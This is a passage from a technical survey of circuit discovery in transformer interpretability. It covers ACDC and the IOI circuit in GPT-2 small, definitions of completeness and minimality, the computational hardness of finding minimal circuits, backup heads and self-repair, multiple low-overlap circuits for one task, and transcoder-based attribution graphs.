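However, if most prompts in the data have the same answer, a fitted constant can push the model towards that answer and make the component look less important than it is. Zeros can also work better than corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The search recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted values.

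### The metric and the unit of removal

The metric determines which edges count as important. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference in IOI, so a search that keeps only edges whose removal lowers it will miss these heads. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the logit difference, it never recovered them. The KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, but even then ACDC found the heads only with very small thresholds. The KL divergence worked better than a task-specific metric for IOI, but worse for the Python documentation task.

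The choice between removing whole components and removing single edges also matters. ACDC could do either. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that its method works on edges to capture how later heads build on earlier ones. A circuit of whole heads doesn't show this, because it keeps every connection between them.

The 26 heads in the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, of which 295 are in different layers. The later head in each of these pairs has three inputs, so there are 885 possible edges between heads. Leaving aside the negative and backup heads, the explanation in the table above requires only 48 edges: 8 from previous-token heads to induction heads, 28 from induction and repeated-token heads to inhibition heads, and 12 from inhibition heads to name movers.

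Wang and colleagues found that the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, but they ablated only heads outside it, so all 885 edges remained available. The 87% therefore doesn't show that the 48 edges are enough by themselves, although path patching supports them separately.

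## What a minimal circuit is and why it is hard to find

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still contain components it doesn't need, or lack components that the full model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their IOI circuit for completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness.

### Completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ the average logit difference when only the components in $S$ run normally. A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. It is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components, the difference

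$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small. In other words, removing any part of the circuit should affect the circuit and the full model alike. Taking $K$ to be empty gives faithfulness, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

Minimality, as Wang and colleagues define it, requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

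$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. A component therefore has to matter, but perhaps only after one has removed something else.

They illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Either circuit alone is faithful but not complete, because removing it leaves an empty circuit, while the full model still has the other one. The two together are complete, and they are also minimal by the definition above, since every component matters once the other circuit is removed.

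Yet deleting one member of this pair would not remove the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' criterion only shows that every component is relevant to how the model does the task. More commonly, a circuit is called minimal if nothing can be removed from it without losing the behaviour. The two senses conflict whenever a model has a backup component, and the rest of this section uses the more common one.

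A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested completeness on a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they built $K$ one component at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. Every component passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value.

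A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. The smaller circuit is better on size and faithfulness, but ablating whole classes of heads, or random sets, affected it much more than the full model, so it is a worse account of the heads the model can use.

### Minimal, minimum and small enough

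Suppose component *a* can carry a behaviour alone, and *b* and *c* can carry it together.

| Components kept | Behaviour | Kind of circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Present | Minimal, and the minimum |
| *b*, *c* | Present | Minimal |
| *a* with *b*, *c* or both | Present | Not minimal |
| Only *b*, only *c*, or none | Absent | Not a circuit for this behaviour |

A greedy search removes a component whenever the behaviour survives without it. If it removes *a* first, the behaviour survives because *b* and *c* remain. The search then can't remove either of them, so it ends with two components although *a* alone would suffice. If it removes *b* or *c* first, it ends with *a* alone.

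The error can be much larger than one component. If the alternative to *a* consists of ten components that must all work together, a search that tests *a* first removes it and keeps all ten. A random order would test *a* first in only one search in 11 on average, but real searches seldom use a random order. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it would always test *a* first if *a* were in a later layer than the others.

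Real circuits rarely match the model exactly, which adds another sense of "small": the fewest edges for an error one is willing to accept. Li and Janson treat circuit discovery as a trade-off between edges and loss. One way to express this is to charge a price $\lambda$ per edge and minimise

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of edges}$$

For example, suppose the best circuits with 10, 50 and 500 edges have losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. If we add a penalty of 0.02 per edge to the loss, the 10-edge circuit is best. The 50-edge circuit is best with a penalty of 0.001, and the 500-edge circuit with a penalty of 0.0001. The circuit therefore has no single size, and a reported size means little without the loss.

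### Tests of one component at a time

Many methods estimate the effect of removing a single component from the intact model. Another test is to ablate every component and then restore a single one. The two tests can give opposite results.

| Arrangement | Remove one from the intact model | Restore one to the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both needed | Either removal destroys the behaviour | Neither restores it |
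| A or B is enough | Neither removal has an effect | Either restores it |
| *a* is enough, or *b* and *c* together | No removal has an effect | Only *a* restores it |

In the first row, A and B each seem responsible for the whole behaviour, so their effects add up to 200%. In the last row, ranking components by the damage from removing each one alone gives all three a score of zero, even though the behaviour depends only on them. Attribution patching has the same problem because it estimates the effects of single removals from the intact model. ACDC partly avoids this problem by testing each edge on an already reduced graph.

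Components that cancel each other cause a different failure. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate it with a network whose output is the XOR of six components. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal signals cancel. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

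and the network's output is simply $x_2$. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality:

| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
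| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

A search that removes one component at a time gets stuck at the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$. The signals from $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, so removing only one of them leaves the other's signal uncancelled, but removing both is harmless. Here, "minimal" means subset-minimal (no proper subset of the circuit also works), and "minimum" means cardinally minimal (no working circuit has fewer components).

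Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The search keeps a component only when removing it would make the current circuit unfaithful. Under monotonicity, removing that component from the smaller final circuit would also make it unfaithful. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* is monotonic, so greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit there, though not always the smallest one.

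The IOI results aren't monotonic. With an allowed error of up to 0.2 in the logit difference, the 13-head circuit is faithful, but the 26-head circuit, which adds 13 more heads to it, is not. A greedy search on GPT-2 small with this criterion is therefore not guaranteed to find even a minimal circuit.

### The size and difficulty of the search

Trying every circuit would avoid these problems, but GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have

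$$2^{32{,}491} \approx 10^{9{,}780}$$

subsets. Even if one knew that the circuit had exactly 48 edges, the number of links between heads in the basic explanation of IOI, there would be about $3 \times 10^{155}$ candidates.

A search can be fast even when there are very many candidates. For example, a road network can have a huge number of routes between two cities, but a route planner can find the shortest one quickly by extending the shortest routes to places along the way. Whether circuit discovery has a similar shortcut is a question for complexity theory.

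*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find a minimal circuit in an MLP, with single neurons as the units. The paper calls an algorithm tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

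| Task | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the model's output | NP-complete | Complete for a class believed harder than NP |
| Count such circuits | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the model's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most $u$ neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
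| Find a minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Tractable | Open |

Even a nearly minimum circuit is hard to find. Under standard assumptions, no tractable algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm.

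Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity $k$ is small, because the running time grows like $2^k \times n$ rather than $2^n$. Finding a small circuit stays hard even if the network has few layers, inputs and outputs, and small weights and biases. It also stays hard if the circuit itself is shallow, narrow and small. The proof does not include the full network's width among these small quantities. A network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons, so one could try every subset of them.

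Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because the search only has to identify one indispensable component. The search lists the components in any order and removes them from the start of the list. The behaviour is intact when none are removed and gone when all are, so it must disappear at some component along the way. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a component, which would take about 15 tests for GPT-2 small's edges. The circuit consists of this component and everything after it, much of which may be unnecessary.

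A single greedy pass takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed, which guarantees local minimality, could take up to 528 million tests, or about ten years at the 0.6 seconds per test that ACDC took on IOI.

### What worst-case hardness says about trained models

The hardness results mean that, under the usual assumptions, no tractable algorithm succeeds on every network. The proofs encode other hard problems as networks, and they don't show that a trained model such as GPT-2 small is a hard case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

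One practical approach is to translate the NP-complete versions of the problem into satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well even though they are just as hard in the worst case. This approach doesn't work for finding a small circuit that works for all inputs, because that task belongs to a harder class.

The theorems differ from ordinary circuit research in other ways. They mostly require the circuit's output to equal the model's, whereas circuit researchers accept some error. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of tolerating error to future work. The results carry over to searches among the neurons of a transformer's MLPs, but they don't directly cover a graph of whole heads and MLPs.

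Still, we can't assume that a fast search has found the minimal circuit. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem in general. They suggest it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits contain unnecessary parts.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

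A circuit is minimal only for a particular set of inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example that removes a model's inputs rather than its components. A fixed classifier of handwritten digits reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. It needs only 11 blocks to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 to reproduce them on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

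Tests on more images might never have revealed the other four blocks. A removal fails if any two inputs that differ only in the removed block receive different decisions. Finding one such pair proves failure, but proving that the removal is safe requires ruling out every such pair. Simas shows that checking even one removal is intractable in general when the model is a compact circuit rather than a full table. Checking the digit classifier was manageable because it is built from decision trees, which divide the inputs into a limited number of regions.

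Hadad and colleagues provide guarantees on how closely a circuit's outputs match those of the full neural network. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to bound how far their outputs can differ. The bound covers every input in a small continuous neighbourhood of chosen images. The ordinary search in the table checks only sampled inputs, and its circuits are faithful on the sample but often not throughout the neighbourhood.

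| Images | Units | Ordinary circuit: size | Faithful throughout | Guaranteed circuit: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | Filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

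The guaranteed circuits are faithful throughout by construction and only slightly larger. The ordinary searches took less than a second each. In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues guaranteed faithfulness for every replacement value that the ablated units could take on a range of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean replacement met that standard.

They can sometimes also prove that a circuit is the minimum by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal destroys the behaviour. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the smallest blocking sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each. The smallest set that does so is {*a*}, and since *a* alone is faithful, it is the minimum circuit.

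This argument requires monotonic faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues ensure it by treating any combination of the components' activations as possible, even though activations in a real network usually depend on one another. Their experiments considered blocking sets of up to three units, and some greedy circuits matched the resulting lower bound exactly. GPT-2 small has 5.7 trillion possible sets of three edges, so the same approach would be impractical there.

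These guarantees apply to small image classifiers, not language models. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) covers language tasks, but its guarantees concern the stability of circuits. The method certifies that some components belong to the circuit and that others don't, and leaves the rest undecided. Its circuits matched EAP-IG's best accuracy of 100% with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. The EAP-IG circuits were therefore far from the smallest possible at that accuracy, but the reductions don't prove that the new circuits are minimal.

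### Whether fewer edges make a better explanation

According to Hadad and colleagues, researchers conventionally treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret. The number of edges in a circuit is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how long an explanation of the circuit has to be.

The basic explanation of IOI has 48 edges. Specifying an arbitrary set of 48 edges out of 32,491 takes about 516 bits. But these edges connect whole groups of heads, so a few rules about which group writes to which describe them all. Assigning 16 of the model's 144 heads to the five groups takes only about 98 bits, and the rules take a few more. A circuit with 30 unrelated edges would have a longer description, despite having fewer edges.

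A complete description must also include what the components compute. The 16 heads contain about 3.1 million weights, and a list of edges specifies none of them. Using whole attention layers as nodes would reduce the number of edges, but each node would then contain more unexplained computation.

How well people can understand a circuit depends on what signals its edges carry, as well as on how long its description is. Merullo and colleagues found that an inhibition channel indicates the first or second name, which makes a connection easier to understand without removing any edges. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits in CodeLlama-13B keep only a tiny share of the edges but remain mostly unexplained.

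The best circuit also depends on its use. In the example above, {*a*} is the shortest account of how the behaviour can arise. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about *b* and *c* as well, because deleting *a* alone changes nothing.

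## Redundancy and multiple circuits for one behaviour

Trained transformers contain components that take over when others are removed. Researchers have also found very different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, so it is unclear whether any one of them is the explanation.

Dense connectivity makes both redundancy and multiple circuits for one behaviour possible. Each component reads the sum of earlier components' outputs, so it makes no difference which of them supplied a signal. Suppose ten heads each add 1 unit along the same direction, and a later MLP responds if the total is at least 5. Any five heads are enough, so there are 252 minimal circuits, and some pairs of them have no heads in common.

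Removing a component can also change what later components do, because they read the residual stream it wrote to. Layer normalisation alone has this effect. If the removed output made up much of the stream's length, it divides what remains by a smaller number, and every other contribution grows.

### Self-repair

The best-known case is the IOI circuit's eight backup name movers, which act mainly when the three name movers are ablated. On the prompts used in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ablating the name movers lowered GPT-2 small's average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

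McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to the score of the predicted token. The ablation effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

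For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of the signal. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's score, compensated by lowering it less when attention contributed less.

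The compensation was only partial, and dropout can't have caused it, because this model was trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages a model to develop backups.

### How co-ablation finds backups

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks like an irrelevant component. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, therefore measures each component's importance twice. The researcher first supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablating the set $M$. For each candidate $u$ outside $S$, the score is

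$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ when $S$ is already removed, and the second is the effect when $S$ is present. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A backup scores high because its effect grows when $S$ is removed. A component that matters equally in both cases scores about zero.

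Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based on one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. In their example, the output contains the term

$$\big(q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big)\,w$$

where $w$ is a direction in the logits, $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation. With $q = 1$, changing $a_b$ has no effect, so both the gradient and the ablation effect are zero, as they are for a component that never affects the output. With $q = 0$, the backup supplies the whole term. The proof doesn't cover scores for pairs of components. A second derivative with respect to $q$ and $a_b$, for instance, would reveal the backup even in the intact model.

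They also show that the second measurement adds information about how a candidate interacts with the three name movers. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of seven interactions, one with each name mover, one with each pair, and one with all three together. CoAx therefore captures all seven without testing each combination, though it can't separate them. Scoring every head in GPT-2 small took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

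The main test was whether the method ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measured in | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Intact model | Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Intact model | AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
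| Model without name movers | Single ablation | 0.758 |
| Model without name movers | Gradient | 0.767 |
| Both | CoAx | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two states matters more than how each effect is measured, since the same comparison with AtP* gave 0.938. The choice of the name movers as the primary set also matters. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how their removal affected the task and the output. When these sets replaced the name movers, the result fell to 0.40. Layer normalisation wasn't the main cause of the backups' growth, because they kept about 80% of it when the normalisation divisors were held fixed.

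This test favours CoAx somewhat, because the original study identified the backups by a similar comparison. CoAx's ranking had an average precision of 0.557, far above the about 0.06 expected from a random ranking, but low enough that heads other than the backups must appear among the highest-ranked ones.

A test without backup labels is therefore more informative. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues fixed eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they couldn't compensate. Fixing the known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and fixing CoAx's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Fixing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

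They also added CoAx's top eight heads to the incomplete circuit, then compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding instead the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed shrank it to 0.18. But those heads' effect on the output when ablated was less like that of the known backups, so a small gap doesn't show that the chosen heads are the right ones.

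The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the measured repair, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding induction heads chosen by CoAx completed the circuit better than adding random heads, but it beat adding the model's next induction heads in only five. CoAx also needs the researcher to name the primary set, so it can complete a known circuit but can't find one from scratch. A natural next test would be the unexplained heads in Wang's map, which mattered for copying mainly when head 4.11 was also missing.

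### Different circuits with the same accuracy

Backups become important only after an ablation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the intact model already contains several nearly separate circuits for one task. (This is not the Chen cited for the theorem about layers.) They dispute the assumption that each ability depends on one unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They argue that researchers rely on this assumption whenever they score a circuit by its match to a known answer or look for the smallest circuit that works.

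They mostly search for sheaves. A sheaf is a circuit that does the task by itself when every other edge carries zero, instead of a value from a corrupted prompt. Their search method, DiscoGP, learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, much like Edge Pruning. To find a sheaf unlike an earlier one with edge set $R$, they minimise

$$T + \alpha\, N + \beta\, Q + \frac{\gamma}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

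The terms $T$, $N$ and $Q$ favour, respectively, accuracy, few edges, and a remainder of the model that fails at the task, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. In the last term, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the current search favours edge $e$. This term therefore penalises reusing edges from $R$.

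On IOI prompts that GPT-2 small always answers correctly, this produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name 100% of the time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5% to 11% and were between 91% and 100% accurate.

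In 20 searches for IOI, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of this size would almost never all share even one edge, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 shared edges.

Other search methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC's result changed with the order in which it visited heads within a layer, and EAP's changed with the names in the prompts. The objective had a large effect too:

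| Search on IOI | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, different random seeds | 100% | 18.5% |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 100% | 4.1% |
| Edge Pruning, matching only the task's answer | 98.7% | 6.4% |
| Edge Pruning, matching all next-token probabilities | 97.0% | 34.0% |

The DiscoGP rows show the overlap between one pair of sheaves, and the Edge Pruning rows show the overlap between the two least similar runs.

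### The three-edge sheaf

The 11 common edges were over 90% accurate by themselves. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three that were still 86.7% accurate: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

This sheaf probably doesn't work the way the model does. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" in the intact model and lowers that name's score. The sheaf has no edges into the head's queries or keys. With zeros in their place, the head attends equally to every position, so it presumably lowers the score of every name in the sentence. Because "John" occurs twice, it would lose more than "Mary", and the sheaf would then succeed through a side effect of the ablation.

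Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing. Cutting all three in the sheaves already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no sheaf with accuracy above 80%.

The search succeeded without the three edges when all the prompts had the same order of names, but that task is much easier. If the repeated name always comes second in the first clause, the right answer is always the first name, and a circuit can succeed without detecting repetition. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can do the mixed task without these edges.

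### The theoretical argument

To explain their results, Chen and colleagues propose that a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, and they prove that such circuits can exist.

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to every logit on every prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same logits.
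3. If a cell contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so some pair has few edges in common.
4. If a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the top token and the runner-up, it predicts the same token.

They attribute the result to superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions, but the proof uses only the fact that contributions add up.

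The proof makes strong assumptions: it treats the output as linear in the edges, although the model has softmax and MLPs and the sheaves remove about 97% of its edges. Being in the same cell also means only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. Chen and colleagues separately assume that the circuits are close to the full model.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$, or about $10^{47}$, circuits. The bound on the number of cells is at least $2^D$, where $D$ is the number of logits times the number of prompts. Even if only the two names' logits count, 78 prompts are enough for it to exceed the number of circuits. The circuits may occupy far fewer cells than the bound allows, but the proof doesn't show this. The case for many circuits in GPT-2 small therefore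 rests on the experiments.

### Complete enumeration in small networks

A partial search may miss circuits or favour unusual ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this by training MLPs small enough for every candidate circuit to be tested. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs.

The term identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. Two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour with the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

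Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly, and the neurons in a single circuit could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm passed it in several parts of the network.

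Finding more than one circuit therefore does not always mean that the search was flawed. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit only has to get four answers right. A language task with many prompts should rule out more candidate circuits, if the test examines more than the final choice.

### Does non-uniqueness rule out a single explanation?

Chen and colleagues say that circuits remain meaningful but that none should count as *the* mechanism behind a task. The argument has four premises:

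1. Circuits with few edges in common can produce the same behaviour in the same model.
2. A circuit that produces the behaviour and passes the usual tests explains how the model produces it.
3. Such circuits are rival explanations rather than parts of one.
4. No accepted test favours one of them over the others.

If all four are true, no single circuit is the explanation. Good evidence supports the existence of such circuits, at least when they are judged by accuracy. Circuits found by pruning a sparse model could have the same problem, since one could repeat those searches with an overlap penalty.

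It is much less clear that a circuit explains the behaviour just because it passes the tests. Choosing the right one of two names is a weak requirement, and even three edges mostly met it. When Edge Pruning had to match all the model's next-token probabilities, the lowest overlap rose from 6.4% to 34.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that it rose merely because this objective retains edges unrelated to the task. That may be partly why, but a circuit that gives the right name for the wrong reason should also be less likely to match the other probabilities. Tests could also require the circuit to respond to further ablations as the full model does, which Wang and colleagues call completeness.

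The circuits may also be parts of one larger mechanism. Both IOI sheaves are subgraphs of a model in which all the edges are active together. If they were independent alternatives, removing the first should leave the second able to do the task. After the removal, the model still contains 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges but is only 46.2% accurate, so the sheaves aren't independent. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere when the first sheaf is missing.

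The sheaves share 64.2% of their nodes, which is only weak evidence that they use the same components with different wiring. Each sheaf includes about 70% of all nodes, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. An explanation that combined the sheaves would also be large, because the 20 IOI sheaves together cover about 23% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the last search still added 141 new ones.

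Another possibility is that heads and MLPs are the wrong units. The example with ten heads has 252 minimal circuits of heads but only one signal, the total along a single direction. A description in terms of that direction would be unique even though no set of heads is. To test this on IOI, one could compare the vectors that different sheaves deliver to the unembedding. Similar vectors would suggest that the sheaves are different routes for one signal, while very different vectors would support the view that they are rivals.

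Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique, and requiring only that it predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. Self-repair makes the control standard hard to meet. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the three name movers, the seemingly obvious targets for disabling IOI, lowers the logit difference by only 11%.

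## Describing a dense model in units with fewer connections

Ten heads that all write the same signal give a graph ten edges, although there is only one signal to explain. More generally, a computation can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose two neurons hold the values $p+q$ and $p-q$, and the next layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p+q\\ p-q\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3p+q\\ 3p-q\end{pmatrix}$$

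All four weights are nonzero, so each neuron affects both outputs. In terms of $p$ and $q$, there are only two connections, since the layer triples $p$ and leaves $q$ unchanged.

This change of units is exact because the layer is linear. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so it generally can't be rewritten in new units this simply. Methods that redescribe a dense transformer therefore usually introduce some error, and their graphs may describe an approximation rather than the model itself.

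### Features instead of neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions. It first computes a strength for each feature and then rebuilds the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the feature strengths, which keeps all but a few features inactive at a time. There are usually many more features than dimensions, which makes sense if the model stores features in superposition.

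An SAE describes what the stream contains at one point, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into another. Researchers describe that step with a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so the virtual weight between features in different layers is a single dot product. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A property that several MLPs pass along can then appear as one feature instead of a chain of features.

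However, a transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that its wider layer can implement functions that the original architecture can't. The transcoder can also gain sparsity by replacing one broad feature with several narrow ones. When Bushnaq's team increased their transcoders' available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion. Barez and colleagues list further problems with SAEs, including duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training.

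### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to draw graphs of what an 18-layer language model does on a single prompt. They built each graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the active features.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error term wherever its output differs from the real MLP's output.
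3. Hold the attention weights, divisors and error terms fixed, so that everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear.
4. Calculate the contribution of each active feature to every later one and to the logits.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, whether directly or through other features.

Let $a_s$ be the activation of a source feature, $d_s$ the direction it writes, and $e_t$ the direction that a later feature reads. The edge between them has the value

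$$a_s\; e_t^\top P\, d_s$$

where $P$ is the fixed linear map from the source's place in the model to the target's, including routes through attention heads. The values of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before ReLU, apart from a constant.

For example, a feature might receive 3 from feature A, 1.5 from feature B, −0.5 from feature C and 1 from error terms, for a total of 5. Features A, B and C account for four fifths of this input. The rest comes from parts of MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce, which the graph does not explain. The software library *circuit-tracer* draws each error term as a node with edges to later features and logits, so a reader can see where the explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

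The linearity is an advantage over attribution patching, which has to estimate effects from a gradient. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a similar approach in GPT-2 small that uses both SAEs and transcoders and computes a node's effect without a linear approximation. But the effect is exact only inside the replacement, with attention held fixed. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers set features to chosen values and observe how the model's output changes.

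### Interference weights

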